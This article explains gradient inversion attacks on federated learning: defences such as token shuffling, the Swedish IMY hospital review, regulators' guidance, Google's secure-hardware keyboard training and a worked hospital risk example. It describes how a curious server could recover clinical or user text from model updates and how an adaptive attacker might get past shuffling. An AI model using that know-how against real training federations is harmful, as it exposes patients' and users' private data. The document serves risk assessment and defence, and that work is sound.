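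Shuffling patches or tokens doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Shuffling 3% of patches raised DeiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.8% to 80.5%. Shuffling half of the tokens in each text raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 70.1% to 70.7%. Shuffling probably helps by adding variety to the training data.

How well the defence works depends heavily on the attack. Against APRIL's analytic attack on DeiT-S, PSNR fell from 18.9 to 11.5 decibels for ordinary images and to 8.1 when the client also shuffled the patches. Against Ye and colleagues' rebuilt gradient-matching attack on ViT-S, PSNR fell only from 14.3 to 13.7. The paper says the defence improved every measure in this test, but SSIM rose from 0.336 to 0.373, which means the reconstruction's structure was slightly closer to the original.

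For text, they ran TAG on Yelp reviews and a small four-layer transformer. ROUGE-1 fell from 39.2 to 1.4, and running the attack six times longer raised it only to 3.7. However, the results table lists a shuffle ratio of 90%, while the text gives 3%. If the table is right, the strong protection comes from far more shuffling than the 50% used in the main accuracy tests. Their examples suggest the ratio matters a lot. At 10%, after 100,000 steps, most of a review of a doctor was still readable, including the hospital's reputation and the comments about surgery and referrals, while at 50% only fragments remained.

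Ye and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the method or uses a span check, and the algebra suggests that such an attacker would do well. Shuffling changes the order of the words but not the words themselves, so the embedding gradient still reveals which words are in the batch. The "unknown" position vector is part of the model, so the server has it too. An attacker could add it to the positions it tests and identify the shuffled tokens, though not their original order. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that the method suits classification much better than text generation, where a model has to learn the exact order of words.

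## What follows for organisations that train large models together?

Small groups of institutions that fine-tune a language model together should treat every update as confidential, because their setup most closely resembles the experiments in which attackers recovered text. Training across thousands of phones hides individual text better, provided the server sees only the combined update. Regulators advise organisations to assess the risk before they start, but there is no standard test for it.

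### How organisations share training in 2026

In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), Daly, Xiao and colleagues mention systems that train on medical records from several hospitals and on financial data from several banks. Meerza and colleagues name law and healthcare as fields where partners fine-tune large language models together. One of the partners or an outside company runs the server and can see each partner's update unless the partners use secure aggregation. An update may cover a few dozen short notes or thousands of long records.

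Researchers have tested attacks under similar conditions. DAGER recovered 512-token court texts from GPT-2, and Meerza and colleagues attacked clinical notes. But these were simulations, and an attack on a working federation could face complications they omitted, such as dropout or an unknown learning rate.

Phone makers work on a much larger scale. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and reports that federated learning has scaled to millions of devices. In Google's older keyboard system, each phone computed a gradient and uploaded it. The server could have read these gradients directly, so Google added secure aggregation and noise. But *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) warns that basic systems don't necessarily require differential privacy and do little to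 stop a malicious provider.

A training round in Google's older system combined updates from 6,500 phones. If each phone contributed only ten tokens, the combined update would cover 65,000. That is about as much text as in the largest tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, where recovery was close to zero. But a single phone's update covers so little text that it could be easy to attack. The phones' privacy therefore depends heavily on the server never having access to an individual update.

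In distributed pretraining methods such as DiLoCo, several data centres each train a copy of the model for many steps before exchanging weight updates, which saves bandwidth. If each site takes 500 steps of 500,000 tokens between exchanges, its update covers 250 million tokens, about 30,000 times the hidden dimension of Llama 3.1 70B.

Whoever combines the changes can see each site's contribution. This is a privacy concern when separate organisations contribute private text, but often a single company owns all the sites and the data. The published tests of DAGER, SOMP and TIGER include nothing close to this scale. DAGER's longest test of local training was 80 steps over the same 16 sentences. Based on the hidden-dimension limit, the amount of text would probably defeat these attacks, but the tests don't confirm this. Even if the attacks fail, the finished model could still reproduce passages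 it has memorised.

### The Swedish hospital case

In autumn 2022, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, that wanted to train a model together. The model would predict whether a heart-failure patient would be readmitted within 30 days. IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) gives the technical details and the authority's reasoning.

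The model used tables of values such as a patient's sex, age and length of stay, and was not a transformer reading clinical notes. The providers used no real patient data during the project. Each provider would train the model locally for an agreed number of passes and send its weights to a central server, which would combine the two sets and send the result back.

IMY found that each provider probably had a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. But it could not rule out that the combined weights would give each provider access to the other's patient data, which would legally count as a disclosure. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, so the providers would have needed a legal basis for that disclosure too. IMY limited its conclusion to this project and said that other forms of federated learning might be different.

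Valadi and colleagues describe this as a judgement about gradient inversion, but IMY's report describes two other attacks:

- **Membership inference** tests whether a record with certain values was in the training data. This could reveal that a 67-year-old woman with a particular blood group has heart failure.
- **Model inversion** starts with a made-up record and changes its values until the model predicts almost certain readmission. IMY treats the resulting record as one that was probably in the training data.

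Both attacks start from the shared model and the attacker's own patient data, and neither needs an individual update. The providers estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks. IMY calls such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome" in its *English Summary*.

The argument about model inversion is weak, because a model can predict near-certain readmission for a patient who doesn't exist. If older patients with long stays usually return, many invented patients of that kind will score close to 1. IMY's judgement is therefore not evidence that gradient inversion works on hospital data, let alone against transformers. But with only two participants, each provider could have subtracted its own weights from the combined ones and obtained the other's exactly, so gradient inversion would also have been worth assessing.

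Valadi and colleagues report that, because of the review, the project was not extended. One of them works at AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the project, so they were well placed to know. They consider the decision a loss for healthcare, and argue that both too much and too little fear of these attacks are harmful.

They add that the Swedish regulatory position has since become more favourable. Their source is not IMY but a government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, which had an IMY specialist among its expert advisers. The inquiry's report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (June 2026), concluded that federated learning protects privacy better than collecting all the data in one place. But it also said, citing IMY's 2023 report, that models may retain personal data, and that organisations should therefore combine federated learning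 with other protections. The inquiry is more positive in tone than IMY's report but doesn't reject IMY's concern.

IMY's later report *Betrodda exekveringsmiljöer för uppkopplade fordon* (2026) examines how secure hardware, one of those other protections, could protect camera and sensor data from Volvo trucks. It covers which security measures are suitable and whether EU data protection law applies to the processing, but it doesn't reassess the hospital project.

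### What other regulators advise

In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, issued an opinion on AI models. According to the Swedish inquiry's summary, an organisation that calls a model anonymous must be able to show that nobody can extract personal data from it, and should consider testing this.

The inquiry points out that no general guidelines exist for such tests. It warns that without them, organisations may add more protection than they need, which makes the data less useful, or give up on sharing data altogether.

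One existing method is the motivated intruder test, in which a competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people using public sources. It would be a poor test of gradient inversion because the likely attacker is a server operator or partner who has the updates and may well have specialist skills. An amateur's failure would therefore be weak evidence that the data is safe.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, also recommends an assessment before an organisation uses any privacy-enhancing technology, according to UKAuthority's *ICO provides considerations for use of federated learning*. The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024) helps organisations weigh the costs and benefits of these technologies, and notes that relatively few have adopted them. In Norway, Datatilsynet's *Finterai* explores the benefits and challenges of federated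 learning for a start-up that wants to help banks detect money laundering without sharing their data.

It is also legally unclear whether updates masked by secure aggregation still count as personal data. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), from a Swedish project on Parkinson's disease and stroke rehabilitation, calls for guidelines on secure aggregation. If masked updates do count as personal data, a hospital could need a legal basis for sending them even though the server can't read them.

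Organisations can at least run known attacks on their own systems. LeakPro, a Swedish project, has built tools for this, including gradient inversion attacks on federated learning. It finished its first phase in October 2025, according to *News & Updates*, and its second phase covers generative language models. If the attacks fail, the test shows only that the ones in the toolkit didn't work, so it needs to be repeated as attacks improve.

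### Google's new keyboard system

On 2 October 2026, Google Research announced a system for training keyboard models in which phones no longer send gradients. They send encrypted training data to a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a server's processor that can prove which code it is running. Daly and colleagues describe the process:

1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in secure hardware. It checks a public log for the service's software and for the policy that lists which programs may process the data.
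2. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to a program on the list.
4. That program trains the model inside the secure hardware, adds noise for differential privacy and releases only the resulting models.

Outsiders can read the training program and check how it adds the noise. In the older system, phone owners could inspect the software on their phones with a lot of effort, but couldn't check what the server did.

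This design removes the target of gradient inversion, because Google's operators never see an individual update. But a breach of the hardware would be more serious, because the attacker would find the training data itself. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels (indirect signals, such as timing, that can reveal what a program is doing). Operators can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain.

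The system also fits the usual definition of federated learning only loosely, because the data leaves the phone. In 2024, Google proposed a new definition based on clients' control over how others use their data rather than on where the computation happens.

Google measures the privacy guarantee with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), where a lower number means stronger privacy. The best English model from the new system had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model it was tested against, which was already in use. A standard formula converts a zCDP of ρ to the more familiar ε:

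$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 3.4 for the new model and 6.1 for the old one. These figures take into account that the same phone may contribute to several rounds.

The stronger guarantee didn't make the keyboard noticeably worse. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

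Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and on Wi-Fi, so some phones took part far more often than others. The new system collects the data first and can then spread each phone's contributions evenly. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, the most times any phone took part fell from eight to three. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to reach a zCDP of 0.232.

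Daly and colleagues also had to prevent leaks caused by restarts. If training crashed and the program repeated a round, it could release two versions of the same result with different noise, and comparing them would reveal more than either alone. The system therefore lets a program restart only from a point after its last release.

So far, Google has used the system for models with up to 10 million parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has more than 12 times as many, and Llama 2 7B has 670 times as many. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need GPUs inside the secure hardware and faster communication between machines. Google also has millions of phones and can average each round's noise over thousands of them, which a group of five hospitals can't do.

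### An illustration: one hospital and 32 notes

In this hypothetical example, a hospital fine-tunes all the weights of a decoder with a hidden dimension of 4,096, such as Llama 2 7B, on 32 clinical notes. It computes a single gradient and sends it to the server without adding noise. The table compares the amount of text with the hidden-dimension limit for this setup and two variations of it.

| Setup | Tokens combined | Multiple of d |
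|---|---|---|
| 32 notes of 100 tokens | 3,200 | 0.8 |
| 32 notes of 500 tokens | 16,000 | 3.9 |
| Five hospitals, each with 32 notes of 100 tokens, using secure aggregation | 16,000 | 3.9 |
| Ten local steps, each on 32 new notes of 100 tokens | 32,000 | 7.8 |

DAGER recovered 128 film-review sentences almost perfectly from this model's gradients, so the hospital should assume that a curious server could read most of the text in 100-token notes.

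With 500-token notes, DAGER should no longer be able to reconstruct sentences, but the server could still learn which words the notes contain from the gradient of the embedding table. Freezing the table might not prevent this, because Llama models add position information only inside attention, so a repeated token enters the first layer as the same vector each time. If the 16,000 tokens include fewer than 4,096 different ones, the first layer's span check could still work. A rare diagnosis or surname among the recovered words might be enough to identify a patient.

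The hospital also needs to know **who can see the update**. If five similar hospitals use secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of their updates, which covers more tokens than the limit even when the notes are short. If only two hospitals take part, secure aggregation doesn't protect them from each other. If the server might send altered weights, the hospital can't rely on the token count, because attacks such as Decepticons get around the limit.

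**Local training steps** help if they add new text. Ten steps on new notes bring the total to 32,000 tokens, while ten passes over the same 32 notes leave it close to 3,200. Training with Adam may also help, because the hospital's update then lacks the simple structure that the span check needs, but an attack designed for Adam might still work.

Training with LoRA would change the assessment more than taking local steps would. At rank 16, even one 100-token note is too long for DAGER's exact check. At rank 256, two such notes would fit, so a hospital that sends a separate update for every one or two notes would still be exposed. A gradual search such as FedSpy-LLM might also recover some text at lower ranks. The hospital should also choose the trainable parts itself, or at least check them, because an adapter directly after the embedding layer could again reveal which words the notes contain.

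**Noise** is the hardest defence to use. With a clipping bound of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the hospital would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.30 to get an ε of 1 for a single update. That is far above the level at which Gemma-3-4B began to lose accuracy in Kalikman and colleagues' test. Even with that much noise, patients with several notes would have weaker protection.

A hospital can add less noise if it works with others. If five hospitals use secure aggregation, each can add noise of about 0.14, and the sum of their updates still contains the required 0.30. Averaging the five updates reduces the noise in the model to about 0.06. That may still hurt accuracy, but much less than if one hospital had to add all the noise alone.

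This hospital could sensibly start with a low-rank LoRA and secure aggregation across several independent partners, then add as much noise as it can without degrading the model too much. These measures would greatly reduce what a curious server could recover with today's attacks.

### Has anyone stolen data this way?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone stealing private data through gradient inversion. The known recoveries come from researchers' experiments, mostly on public datasets. Some of those datasets contain real personal information, such as the names and phone numbers in the Enron emails, but it was already public.

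The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because a curious server leaves no traces for its victims to notice. It could also save the updates and attack them years later with better methods. But an attacker who wants hospital records may find it easier to steal a password than to invert a gradient, which could be one reason no cases have come to light.
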